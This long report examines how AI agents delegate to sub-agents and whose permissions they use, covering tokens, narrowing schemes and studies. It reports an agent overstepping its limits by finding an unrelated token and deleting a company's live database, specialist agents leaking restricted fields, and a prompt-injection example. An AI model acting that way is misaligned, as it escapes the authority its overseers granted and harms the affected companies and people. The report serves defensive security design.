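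Codex has an override much like Claude Code's. When it creates a sub-agent, it reapplies the choices the developer made during the session, even if the agent's file has other defaults. This includes `--yolo`, the option that turns off both approvals and the sandbox. In Claude Code, a sub-agent limited to a list of reading tools would keep that limit despite such a choice. Codex's read-only setting is part of the sandbox policy, so by OpenAI's description a choice the developer makes during the session can replace it.

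If nobody is available to approve a sub-agent's action, for instance because Codex is running as part of an automatic process, any action that needs approval fails unless someone approved it beforehand. The error then goes back to the parent agent.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" setting that lets Codex create sub-agents without a request from the user, but keeps the limits on their number and nesting depth. Under the older setting, the user has to ask for delegation in each turn, and standing instructions in the project's files don't count as a request.

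Even when there are many sub-agents, each can receive the developer's own wording. Codex has an experimental function that takes a table and starts one worker for each row. The instruction is a template, such as a request to review a component owned by a particular team, and Codex fills in the component and team from the row. If the developer wrote the template, every worker gets the developer's wording, unlike the single reviewer in the bug fix.

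### A billing complaint

In customer service, the person with the problem and the person with the authority are different people. *Multi-Agent Delegation with Sub-Agents*, published by Macha, a product for building support agents, gives an example of delegation in which someone tells the support agent that the customer on ticket 4521 is asking why the company charged them twice this month. The wording suggests that the message comes from a member of staff.

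The support agent reads the ticket in Zendesk, a program for managing customers' requests, and recognises a billing question. It writes a task for a sub-agent, the Billing Specialist, which is connected to the payment service Stripe. The Billing Specialist looks up the customer, checks the invoices and returns an explanation. The support agent turns this into a friendly reply and sends it through Zendesk, so the customer appears to be dealing with only one agent.

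The Billing Specialist's permissions depend on how the chain started. During a live chat, Macha's sub-agents can only read. They can search and fetch data but can't send replies or update records, because Macha wants a human involved in any change to an outside system. When a trigger started the support agent, Macha lets sub-agents write as well because no human is present.

Suppose the company sets up a trigger that starts the support agent for each new ticket, the same complaint arrives at night, and the Billing Specialist is allowed to write. In Macha's example, the Billing Specialist still could not issue a refund, because its three Stripe tools only look things up. But Macha also suggests a refund chain in which one sub-agent checks the order in the online shop, another issues the refund in Stripe and a third updates the ticket. If the trigger set off that chain, a customer's message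 could lead to a payment before any employee had read it.

So the sub-agents have the most power when nobody is watching. The practical case for this is that an employee in a live chat can make the change by hand, so the read-only rule is only a minor inconvenience. If a triggered chain could only read, someone would have to finish every ticket in the morning, which would defeat the purpose of automating the work. The company also gave a standing authorisation when it chose the trigger. But with nobody watching, the safety of a refund depends on what the company decided when it set up the trigger: which tickets start the chain, which tools the sub-agents have and how much they may pay. A limit on compensation helps only if it applies to the sub-agents' combined payments.

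The read-only rule applies only to sub-agents, but in Macha's own example the support agent replies to the customer during the chat. A reply can be harder to undo than a mistaken refund, which the company can at least ask the customer to return. If the Billing Specialist confused two customers with the same name, the reply would reveal one customer's invoices to the other, and a correction could not undo the disclosure. A mistaken promise in a reply may also bind the company.

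The rule also depends on the human in the chat being entitled to make the change, which is usually true of an employee. If a company put the same agent on its website, that human would be the customer, whose agreement to receive a refund would not be a safeguard. The customer might also claim that a manager has already agreed to the refund, and the support agent might repeat the claim in its brief to the Billing Specialist. The Billing Specialist can check the invoices in Stripe, but it has no tool to check whether the manager agreed.

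When a trigger starts the agents, the authoriser is whoever configured the agents and the trigger, perhaps months earlier. Macha's AI builder creates agents from a description and can pick existing agents as sub-agents and connect them, so an administrator who asked it for help with billing tickets may have accepted a chain without deciding each connection in it. Macha limits chains to three levels and prevents them from running in a circle.

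### One alert, from triage to response

Security teams use software that raises an alert when activity on their company's systems matches a rule. Most of the work is telling real attacks from harmless events. Suppose an employee's laptop triggers an alert by running a suspicious command in PowerShell, a tool for controlling Windows computers. Google's Triage and Investigation Agent can investigate the alert without anyone asking it to. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* explains that automatic investigations are on by default once a company with the necessary administrator permissions has opted in.

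The agent waits five minutes for related events to arrive, then begins triage. It checks the details of the alert and stops if the activity is clearly harmless. Otherwise it gathers context, a step called enrichment. It checks Google's records of known threats for the files and addresses involved, finds out when each first appeared in the company's systems, searches the network traffic, and reconstructs which program on the laptop started which. It runs several of these steps in parallel, then plans further searches to fill the gaps. After about a minute on average, it gives a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level and an explanation.

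The response comes from a playbook, a fixed series of steps that staff prepared in advance. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* suggests using the agent's verdict as a condition in the playbook. If the verdict is "malicious", the playbook isolates the laptop from the network, and if it is "suspicious", the playbook marks the case for review. Staff can add a step that waits for an analyst's approval. In Google Cloud's example, an analyst opens a critical case and finds that the isolation is either pending approval or already complete.

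This chain contains only one agent. The parallel searches are steps in its investigation, and the playbook is ordinary automation that acts on its verdict. Even so, the authorisation is less direct than in the bug fix with five sub-agents, because neither the person who left automatic investigations on nor the person who wrote the playbook had heard of this laptop or this command. The number of agents in a chain is therefore a poor guide to how directly a person authorised the action.

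TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that Google is testing an agent that writes new detection rules. An agent could then write the rule that starts the triage agent, whose verdict starts the playbook. CrowdStrike, another security company, already offers workflows that combine its own agents with those of customers and other companies, according to its product page *Charlotte Agentic SOAR*. The customer defines what starts each workflow and what passes between the agents, and sets a single level of autonomy for every action in the workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous.

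The argument for deciding in advance is that attacks can move quickly. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign (tricking people by email into giving up access) that lasted about fourteen days. A year later, comparable activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. The figures come from a product announcement, but if they are even roughly typical, a company that waits for an off-duty analyst to respond will often be too late.

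Isolating a laptop is easy to reverse, although the employee loses some working hours. Isolating a server that runs a factory could cost far more. Closing a case can be worse, because a real attack dismissed as a false alarm is no longer on an analyst's list to review. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts that it judges to be false alarms and leaves real threats open for an analyst. When an employee reports an email, the report starts the process, but the agent's authority to close the alert comes from the administrator who set it up.

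### A trial with 167 analysts

Microsoft has tested an earlier version of this agent, which handled only reported emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the trial, in which 167 security analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top of the list. A third group had the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved.

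The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft's employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so to see how analysts deal with its mistakes, Bono gave some emails the wrong verdict and a plausible explanation taken from another email. Every analyst's list included one malicious email marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as malicious.

In the headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no errors and that analysts never look at emails it has cleared. The product does work that way, and leaving those emails out accounts for 83% of the gain. Bono puts the agent's real accuracy on large samples close to 80%, which reduces the gain to 5.0 times. If a fifth of the emails are malicious, instead of about an eighth, it falls to 3.1 times. These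 lower figures are still large, and they are the better guide.

The analysts' answers to individual emails matter more for human control.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct answers without the agent | Correct answers with its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 83% | 54% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. When the agent wrongly marked a malicious email as harmless, the share of analysts who noticed fell from 83% to 54%, though analysts did not simply accept the agent's alarms.

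The trial's results suggest that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared would meaningfully improve detection, although Bono concludes that there is little point because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. An agent that finds 80% of malicious emails passes those to analysts, who confirm 88% of them, so the company catches about 70%. Analysts without the agent caught 79%, though that difference may also be chance. If analysts with the agent also read the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the malicious ones it missed, bringing the total to about 81%. A company may reasonably decide that the extra 11 points are not worth the analysts' time. It could also have analysts check a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since people who hadn't seen it did best.

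The planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and the trial involved one agent rather than a chain. It still suggests a risk whenever a person approves a finished conclusion. An analyst in the trial could open the email itself, while a developer who reads a reviewer's summary of three verifiers' reports usually has less evidence to check.

### How common sub-agents are

Products with sub-agents are easier to find than data on how much people use them. Willison's list of coding products is evidence about features, and the documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI gives limits and defaults, but a ceiling of 1,000 agents per run doesn't show how many a typical run uses.

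Google says its security triage agent processed more than 5 million alerts in the previous year (SiliconANGLE, April 2026). A single agent with tools handled each investigation, so the figure doesn't measure the use of sub-agents. TechInformed notes that Google published neither the agent's false-positive rate nor detailed criteria for when containing an attack requires human approval.

Individual companies, such as AstraZeneca and OpenAI, have described the agents they use for data analysis. AstraZeneca has more than twenty and OpenAI has one. Their accounts show that both designs work in practice, but companies that give talks about their agents are not a representative sample. Macha's guide to customer service agents contains no usage figures.

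None of these numbers comes from a lab's study of its users or an academic survey of deployed agents, either of which would be much better evidence. The most useful figures would be the share of sessions in which an agent delegates, the usual number of sub-agents, and how many of them change something rather than only read. Without these figures, the best clue is how products behave by default. Coding probably has the most sub-agents of the four uses, because Claude Code has several built in and delegates to them without being asked.

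## Whose permissions a sub-agent uses

Before a database returns rows to a query agent, it checks whether the identity the agent is using may read them. In the sales director's chain, that identity could be the director's, the agent's own or that of the colleague who built the agent. The director sees the same chat window in each case, but the identity determines which data the agents can read and which name appears in the database's log.

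### Four arrangements

Under impersonation, an agent uses a person's own credentials, such as a password or a token that the person created for other work. The system receiving the request cannot distinguish the agent from the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, rates this as high-risk because the log does not show which of the two acted.

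User pass-through also gives the agent the person's permissions, but through a separate token that can have its own limits. South argues that the token should ideally name both the person and the agent. Databricks offers a version called user authorisation, formerly "on-behalf-of". Microsoft's *Authentication for AI agents* explains that the developer first selects the kinds of access the agent needs, such as running SQL queries. Each time someone sends the agent a request, Databricks restricts that person's credentials to those kinds of access and forwards the resulting token to the agent. The person's own permissions apply to every table, including any filters that hide rows and masks that hide columns.

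By default, however, a Databricks agent uses a service account, which Databricks creates automatically for every agent that a company deploys as an app. All users then get the same access. Microsoft describes this as the most common case, and it suits an agent that answers questions from documents any employee may read. User authorisation is still in preview, and an administrator must enable it before developers can use it.

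An agent can also run on the credentials of whoever built it. Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces* says that a maker who connects a Copilot Studio agent to Genie can have it use each user's own credentials or send every query under the maker's. Microsoft warns that with the maker's credentials, users may see data they have no right to, and tells makers to confirm first that their own access is right for every user. This is hard to ensure because a maker's access reflects the maker's job, and it may grow after a promotion without anyone considering the agent.

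### The sales director's question under each arrangement

Suppose the director may read sales and product costs for the northern region, but not other regions' figures or the rebates that suppliers pay the company. The chain's service account can read all of these, because the finance team uses the same agents. The data engineer who built the agents can also read the payroll.

| Arrangement | What the query agents can read | Name in the database's log |
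|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Everything the director can read | The director |
| User pass-through | The same, within the kinds of access that the developer selected | The director, and also the agent if the token names both |
| Service account | Sales, costs and rebates for all regions | The service account |
| Builder's credentials | Sales, costs and rebates for all regions, and the payroll | The builder |

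Suppose margin fell mainly because a supplier stopped paying a rebate. If the query agent that looks into costs uses the service account, it finds this, and the director reads about a confidential supplier contract in the summary. The log shows only that the service account read the rebate table, as it does whenever the finance team asks a question. If the agent uses the builder's credentials instead, the log lists the read under the name of an engineer who had nothing to do with the request.

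User pass-through keeps the rebate from the director, but it can also make the answer wrong. The agent that looks into costs finds nothing unusual, another agent reports slightly larger discounts, and the summary gives the discounts as the cause. Snowflake's *Access control and authentication* explains that when a user's role lacks access to one of an agent's tools, the agent by default continues with its other tools and reports the missing one as a warning. A company can make the run fail instead. Row filters are harder to notice because the query succeeds but returns fewer rows. The analysis agent receives only two figures and a sentence from each query agent, so it could easily overlook missing data. A company that uses pass-through should at least have its query agents report every table they tried to read and couldn't.

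### Several arrangements in one chain

Companies can mix these arrangements. A Databricks agent can search a shared index of documents with its service account and query tables with the user's permissions. A Snowflake agent runs with the role (a named set of permissions) that the user has selected, which amounts to user pass-through. But one of the agent's tools may be a stored procedure (a program saved in the database), and some procedures run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's. The director might then get an average rebate from such a procedure without being able to open the rebate table. The company may want this, but it lets whoever wrote the procedure decide what the director can learn from the table.

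The permissions in use can change when one agent hands work to another. Until 30 September 2026, Databricks offered developers the Supervisor API, which ran an orchestrator's loop for them. According to Databricks' *Build a custom agent using the Supervisor API (deprecated)*, its tools ran under the service account by default, and developers could switch most of them to the user's permissions. The exception was another agent deployed as an app, which the orchestrator could call only under the service account. With the other tools switched, the director's permissions would have applied when the orchestrator queried Genie, but not when it handed work to such an agent. Databricks now advises developers to write the loop themselves, so their own code has to pass on the user's token.

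An employee who asks Genie a question directly avoids this gap. Unity Catalog, the permission system in Databricks, checks the employee's permissions on every table when the query runs, and Microsoft notes that no setting in Genie can override this check. The gap occurs when a maker sets up another agent to pass questions to Genie and connects that agent to Genie with the maker's own credentials.

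### A specialist that can read more than the requester

The most serious problem arises when an agent with broad permissions fulfils a request from another agent whose user has no right to the data. This can happen without anyone meaning to break a rule. The user asks a question, the assistant is allowed to consult a specialist agent, and the specialist is allowed to read the data. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, because it doesn't check who it is acting for.

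Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often this happens in simulated companies. They built five workflows in which each agent's actions can look reasonable on their own while the result breaks a company rule. In one, several service agents each pay a customer a permitted sum, and the total exceeds a cap. The researchers analysed 1,158 runs, with ten models from seven vendors in each workflow. Ninety of the runs tested delegation.

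The delegation test has two agents, an employee's assistant and a specialist in HR, finance or security. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it has to pass the employee's question to the specialist. The specialist's database tool returns a complete record, including four fields that the employee may not see and never asks for. In one recorded run, an employee named Alex asks about a third-quarter budget. Alex may see six fields, including the project's owner and its budget's public status. The finance specialist reads the whole record and also returns the acquisition status, the forecast variance, the executive reserve and a vendor's sealed bid of $2,437,910. The assistant passes all four on to Alex.

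Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78%), according to a model that judged each run and had to quote the passage that disclosed the information. Ma and colleagues had also planted a unique marker in each restricted field, but a search for exact markers found only 32 of these disclosures. The judge's count is the better measure because agents often paraphrased. One answer gave a forecast variance as "18% unfavorable variance", which discloses the number without including the marker. A search for a simple list of telltale phrases found 64 of the judge's 70 cases and flagged none of the other 20 runs.

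Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the ten models, disclosed restricted information in one of its nine runs. GPT-5.5 did so in three, and four models did so in all nine. Nine runs per model are too few to rank the models.

The assistant rarely stopped restricted information from being passed on. Specialists disclosed restricted fields in 73 runs, and the assistant passed them on in 70 of those. The three exceptions all came from one model in one of the three subject areas. This isn't surprising, since the assistant had no list of what Alex was allowed to see, but it means that adding another agent to the chain doesn't automatically add a check on permissions.

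### What the specialists withheld, and what they never asked

In the 30 HR runs, none of the models' answers disclosed a colleague's pay, but 21 disclosed performance ratings, and 21 disclosed whether the colleague was on a performance plan or a watch list. In security, 27 of 30 answers disclosed the status of an incident. The models seem to have followed a general sense of which facts are private, and most people would consider salary the most private. A company's permissions don't follow that sense, and might let a payroll clerk see every salary but no performance ratings.

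The specialist could also find this out through a tool that sent a question back. The software behind the tool would reply with the employee's verified identity and the list of permitted fields. Specialists used the tool eight times across six runs, always after reading the full record. They asked business questions, such as which fiscal year applied, and never asked who the employee was or what the employee was allowed to see. The software sent the identity and the list anyway, but no specialist used them to withhold anything.

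The tool's description said only that it would send a question to the agent that had delegated the task, so a specialist had no reason to expect it to return a trustworthy answer about permissions. Specialists might have used a tool named "check the requester's permissions" more, and a company could easily try that. But it might not be enough, since in the six runs the specialists had the right answer and ignored it.

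Ma and colleagues deliberately chose unsafe settings. The hand-over did not mention the employee's permissions, the database tool did not filter fields, and the specialist was instructed to trust the assistant and give complete answers. The restricted fields were also relevant to the question. So 78% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real companies, which may well have one or more of the missing protections. But the models in the test rarely made up for missing controls by themselves, and the default settings of real products leave out some of the same controls. For instance, a Databricks agent with a service account does not apply the individual user's permissions unless a developer adds them.

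### Sending the requester's permissions with the task

The researchers then repaired the workflow. Every hand-over to the specialist now needs four entries: the employee the chain is working for, the person or project the question is about, the fields the employee may see, and the question itself. The software takes the first two from its own records and the list of fields from the company's policy, so the assistant cannot invent them. If an entry is missing or malformed, the specialist doesn't start. The researchers also changed the specialist's instructions to require that it return only what the employee may see.

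In 20 new runs, no restricted field reached the employee, and all 20 answers passed the test of whether they had dealt with the task. This result is encouraging and fits the diagnosis that the missing permissions were the cause, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase "from 78% to zero" makes it seem.

- The 20 runs all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the original delegation test. Nobody knows how often it would have disclosed the fields without the repair.
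- Zero in 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.
- An answer passed the test if it contained at least one keyword from the task. In one of the repaired runs, the assistant called the specialist three times without the required entries, and the software refused each call. The assistant then told the employee from the public directory that the allocation was pending and that Morgan Chen owned the project. That is a safe answer, but the specialist contributed nothing to it.

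None of the ten original models is from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may ask about permissions more often. A company still shouldn't rely on that, because the fix takes little effort and most of it works with any model.

The repaired specialist still reads the whole record and still depends on a model following instructions to leave out the restricted fields. User pass-through would be stricter. If the finance specialist had queried the database with Alex's permissions, the database would not have returned the sealed bid, and the specialist could not have disclosed it. This is a good argument for making pass-through the normal arrangement whenever an employee asks an agent to look something up. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because some chains deliver results to several people, some aren't started by a person, and some are started by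 a person who has far too many permissions.

### When the answer goes to a group

South gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent uses the chief's permissions, which cover salaries, so when a colleague asks about staff costs, it may post salaries where the whole channel can read them. User pass-through has worked as designed, since the finance chief is allowed to see every figure in the answer.

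To be safe, the agent should use only data that every member of the channel may read. If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the sets of data that the *n* members may read, this is *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ. Each added member can shrink this set and make the agent less useful. If one member is a new intern, the set may contain little more than company-wide information such as the holiday calendar. South adds that agents have no standard method for working out the overlap. The login standards that most companies use are designed for an agent that acts for one person at a time.

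In group chats in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, Copilot posts its answer at once if everyone in the chat has access to the sources. Otherwise, Microsoft says, the person who asked gets a private preview and can approve or reject sharing it. Agents for SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage system, also leave the decision to the person who asked. According to Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams*, the others see a notice that someone is reviewing the answer, and the shared answer names the person who requested, reviewed and shared it.

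This preview is a sensible compromise because it interrupts people only when access differs. It also has the requester authorise the disclosure under their own name. But people who are allowed to read something aren't always allowed to share it. The finance chief can probably do both with salaries. An HR assistant may only be allowed to read them, but the preview would show both people the same approve button.

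Another approach is to limit who can ask. Microsoft's *How to get answers to questions using Channel Agent* explains that only members of a channel can ask its agent questions, and that the agent does not work if people from outside the company are present. However, employees who don't belong to the channel can still see the questions and answers.

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how Shane Mac, the head of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent to report on his own bank accounts. Mac told it to report only to him, in a group chat he had with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". It instead posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in a company channel called "Exec-team". Mac had connected the company's chat program to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. If each agent had had its own connections,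 the CFO agent could not have posted there.

### When no user is present

User pass-through works only when there is a user whose permissions the agent can use. Databricks can supply a user's credentials only when someone makes a request, so trying to load them when the agent starts up causes an error. A refund chain that a trigger starts at night has no employee whose permissions it could use, and the same is true of an agent that investigates a security alert. The company then has to use a service account or the builder's credentials, which brings back the risk of the confused deputy. The customer whose ticket starts the refund chain has no permissions in the company's systems, yet the Billing Specialist can read every customer's invoices.

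A long task can outlast the login session of the person who authorised it. South describes an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, ordering equipment, creating an entry in the HR system and enrolling the employee in benefits. The manager who asked for this logs out after an hour, and tokens tied to the manager's session soon expire. South proposes giving the agent a lasting identity separate from the manager's, along with a standard way to ask the right person to approve exceptions, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit. An existing OpenID standard lets an agent send that person a request and continue with other steps while it waits.

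A lasting identity is useful to an attacker too, as South points out, because it works for weeks and reaches several systems. It also keeps working if the manager leaves the company. If that happened in the second week, pass-through would cut the agent off and leave the new employee without a laptop, while a lasting identity would let the agent finish even though the manager no longer had any authority. The company would surely want that for a laptop but not for a signing bonus, so it needs to decide which steps may continue after the manager's authority ends.

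### When the user can do too much

Many employees have more access than any one task needs. If a request to a Snowflake agent names no role, the agent uses the user's default role, plus any other roles active in the user's session. A director who once sat on an acquisitions committee may still have a role that gives access to the committee's files. A person rarely uses such leftover access, but an agent searching for the cause of a problem will try any table that looks relevant. The limits Databricks puts on the user's token don't solve this, because they restrict kinds of access, such as SQL queries, rather than access to particular tables.

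In the best-known accident with excessive permissions, an AI coding agent working without sub-agents deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. Aquino (2026) interviewed the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. The whole incident took nine seconds, and the explicit safety rules in the project's configuration did not prevent it.

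Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were also lost and the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. Railway had other backups off-site and recovered all the data. Its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to those commands.

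The specialist agents in the study by Ma and colleagues used their own access as their builders intended, and the fault was in the hand-over. At PocketOS there was no hand-over; the agent took a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and Railway's system treated the command like any other with a valid token. This was impersonation. User pass-through would not have helped, because Crane was entitled to delete the volume. But he had given the agent only a routine task in staging, which authorised far less than his account could do.

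An agent can therefore exceed its authority without creating sub-agents, so forbidding them doesn't remove this risk. Sub-agents could still make such an accident more likely, because each one with shell access on that machine could have found the same file.

The easiest change would have been to use a token with less access. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and can limit a project's token to one environment. The token in the file had full account access. Abdelwahab partly blames this on Railway's design, which did not make clear which type to pick. With a token limited to the staging environment, the command to delete the live database would have returned an error.

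## Narrowing permissions at each hand-over

User pass-through keeps a chain of agents within the sales director's own permissions, but the director can read far more than a question about margin requires. Narrowing removes the excess by giving each agent only the permissions its part of the task needs, and no more than the agent that gave it the task has.

### The subset rule on the sales director's chain

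Let *P*₀ be the director's permissions, *P*₁ those of the analysis agent, and so on up to *P*ₙ for the agent that finally acts. The subset rule is

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *P*ₙ

so each set lies within the one before it. An action may go ahead only if every link in the chain permits it, which means that it must belong to *P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as this intersection, minus any permissions that have expired.

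Suppose the director is allowed to read 40 tables. The analysis needs six of them: two on discounts, two on costs and two on product mix. The chart agent needs no tables because it works from result rows that the analysis agent sends it.

| Agent | Tables under plain inheritance | Tables after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis agent | 40 | 6 |
| Query agent for discounts | 40 | 2 |
| Query agent for costs | 40 | 2 |
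| Query agent for product mix | 40 | 2 |
| Chart agent | 40 | 0 |

Narrowing limits what an agent can access when it goes wrong. Suppose a customer types instructions into the comment field of an order, and the query agent for discounts reads and obeys them, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. The instructions could make the agent access any of the 40 tables under plain inheritance, but only two after narrowing.

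A sub-agent that inherits access to all 40 of its parent's tables still satisfies the subset rule, because every set is a subset of itself. The rule stops agents from gaining permissions, and software can enforce it without any information about the task. But cutting access from 40 tables to six requires someone to know what the task needs. Tallam asks for a strict subset at each hand-over, but this hardly helps, because access to 39 tables would qualify. Requiring a strict subset would also rule out a sub-agent that takes over all of its parent's remaining work and needs the same access.

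If the sets are nested, any action in the last set is also in all the others, so checking only the last agent's permissions is enough as long as no permissions change. But an administrator might withdraw the director's access to the discount tables at noon, while the query agent holds a token from 11:55 that still lists them. A system that checks only the last link would run the query, while one that checks every link would refuse it.

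Some existing systems break the rule that a sub-agent should have no more access than its parent. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's definition can connect it to a server that its parent can't use. In the delegation test by Ma and colleagues, the specialist agents could read records that the assistant could not.

### Token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use someone's calendar. One of its extensions lets software trade one token for another, which gives a company an opportunity to narrow permissions at each hand-over. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out the procedure. On the director's chain, it would work like this:

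1. The analysis agent holds a token that represents the director. When it hands over the work on discounts, this token goes to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The request can name the database, the permissions wanted and the agent that will act.
3. The server checks the request against the company's policy, and either refuses or issues a new token.
4. The query agent presents the new token to the database.

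The main contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "sales-director@example.com",
  "aud": "https://database.example.com",
  "scope": "read:discounts read:orders",
  "act": {
    "sub": "discount-query-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "analysis-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person on whose behalf the chain is working. The "aud" field is the system that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permissions. The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. A longer chain would have more nested "act" fields, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

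Jones and colleagues state that the receiving system must base access decisions only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only". So the database may refuse the query agent, but not because the analysis agent came before it. The nested fields also contain only identities, so the database can't use them to check whether the analysis agent ever had permission to read the discount tables.

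Any narrowing therefore has to happen at the authorisation server, and the standard does not require it. The field for requested permissions is optional, and so is the token that identifies the acting agent. Without that token, the new one would name only the director. Jones and colleagues do suggest limiting a token's permissions and lifetime to reduce abuse, and the new token in their main example lasts one minute.

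Muruaga (2026) objects in *Bounded Agents* that recording a chain of agents does not narrow the permissions passed along it. The standard does allow a token to list five agents in the correct order and still give the last one access to all 40 tables. A company can fix this with a server policy that sets a maximum scope for each agent, but it has to write that policy itself.

### Macaroons and Biscuits

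With token exchange, the authorisation server has to take part in every hand-over. A Claude Code workflow with 300 sub-agents would need 300 exchanges. South considers this suitable for centrally managed systems. For looser networks of agents, South points to Macaroons and Biscuits, token formats that let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer.

A Macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature that protects them. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes the first signature as

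*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the key and practically impossible to reverse. To restrict the token, the analysis agent adds a caveat *c*₁, such as "only these six tables", and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). It passes on *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The database has *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and compare signatures. The query agent can add a second caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the first without *s*₀, which it cannot work out from *s*₁.

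In this format, the database accepts a request only if it satisfies every caveat, so every link in the chain must permit the action. The query agent would gain nothing by adding a caveat that mentioned the payroll table, because the first caveat still limits it to the six tables.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an orchestrator could add caveats that limit a token to a task, a number of uses, a time period or a recipient, provided the system checking the token can interpret them. A caveat such as "only for the margin question" would be useless if the database could not identify which question a query belonged to.

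*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that any system that checks Macaroons needs the secret key and could use it to forge them. This is tolerable within one company, but much less so when a chain uses several outside services. Biscuits avoid the problem with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. A Biscuit consists of signed blocks, and each holder can add a block with further restrictions. *Vouchsafe* (2026) explains that the blocks can contain facts, rules and checks in a small logic language, so a Biscuit could allow refunds below €100 only for orders from the past month.

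Prakash's own scheme, the Agent Identity Protocol, builds on Biscuits. The token's first block sets the limits for the whole chain, and each agent that delegates adds a block naming the recipient, the reduced permissions and the purpose. Each hand-over adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, though these came from six categories that Prakash chose.

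The nested actor fields in a token from an OAuth exchange can hold a record of the original chain, so Prakash overstates the contrast with OAuth by claiming that the token has no such record. But Prakash is right that in standard OAuth only the server can narrow a token.

Narrowing can also limit how much and how long a permission can be used. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes tokens that each cover a single action on a single resource. When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource stay the same, the number of permitted calls and the lifetime may not increase, and the number of further hand-overs must decrease. An orchestrator then narrows the range of permitted actions by choosing which tokens to pass on. In the paper's example policy, a token for sending money covers one call and lasts 30 seconds. Before each call, a gateway follows the chain back to the original token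 and checks the signature, the limits and the validity of every link.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on two sets of prompt injection attacks. With GPT-5.4, no attack from either set succeeded. In all their tests, the agents' success rate on the user's task stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the unprotected agents' rate. This is good evidence for checking each tool call outside the model. It is weaker evidence for narrowing permissions, which they tested only in smaller scenarios of their own.

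### A ceiling for agent sessions

Snowflake takes a simpler approach and applies one limit to a whole session. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, a company can now limit the privileges of agents that act for a user. An agent gets only the privileges that the user has and the limit allows. In one of Snowflake's examples, agents can read the whole account but write only to a shared test database and the user's personal database.

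An administrator can set the ceiling for everyone or for particular users, and a user can set a tighter one for a single chat. An application can also attach a ceiling to a token for one task. The token ceiling comes closest to narrowing permissions at each hand-over, because the application could request a separate token for each query agent. The administrator's ceiling on its own would apply equally to the analysis agent and its query agents.

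The ceiling would help with the leftover access to acquisition files that a director might have from an old committee role. But Snowflake's documentation reveals several gaps:

- An agent under a "read-only" ceiling that allows stored procedures can still change tables through those that run with their owner's permissions.
- Blocking a role does not remove privileges that the user's main role inherits from it.
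- If a user has a session policy of their own, it replaces the company-wide one entirely. Should it contain no ceiling, the agent has the user's full access.
- Snowflake doesn't recognise every agent. One that connects with an ordinary personal access token normally counts as a person, so the administrator's ceiling does not apply.

The last gap is probably the most serious, because an agent that searches a computer for credentials, as the one at PocketOS did, may well find such a token.

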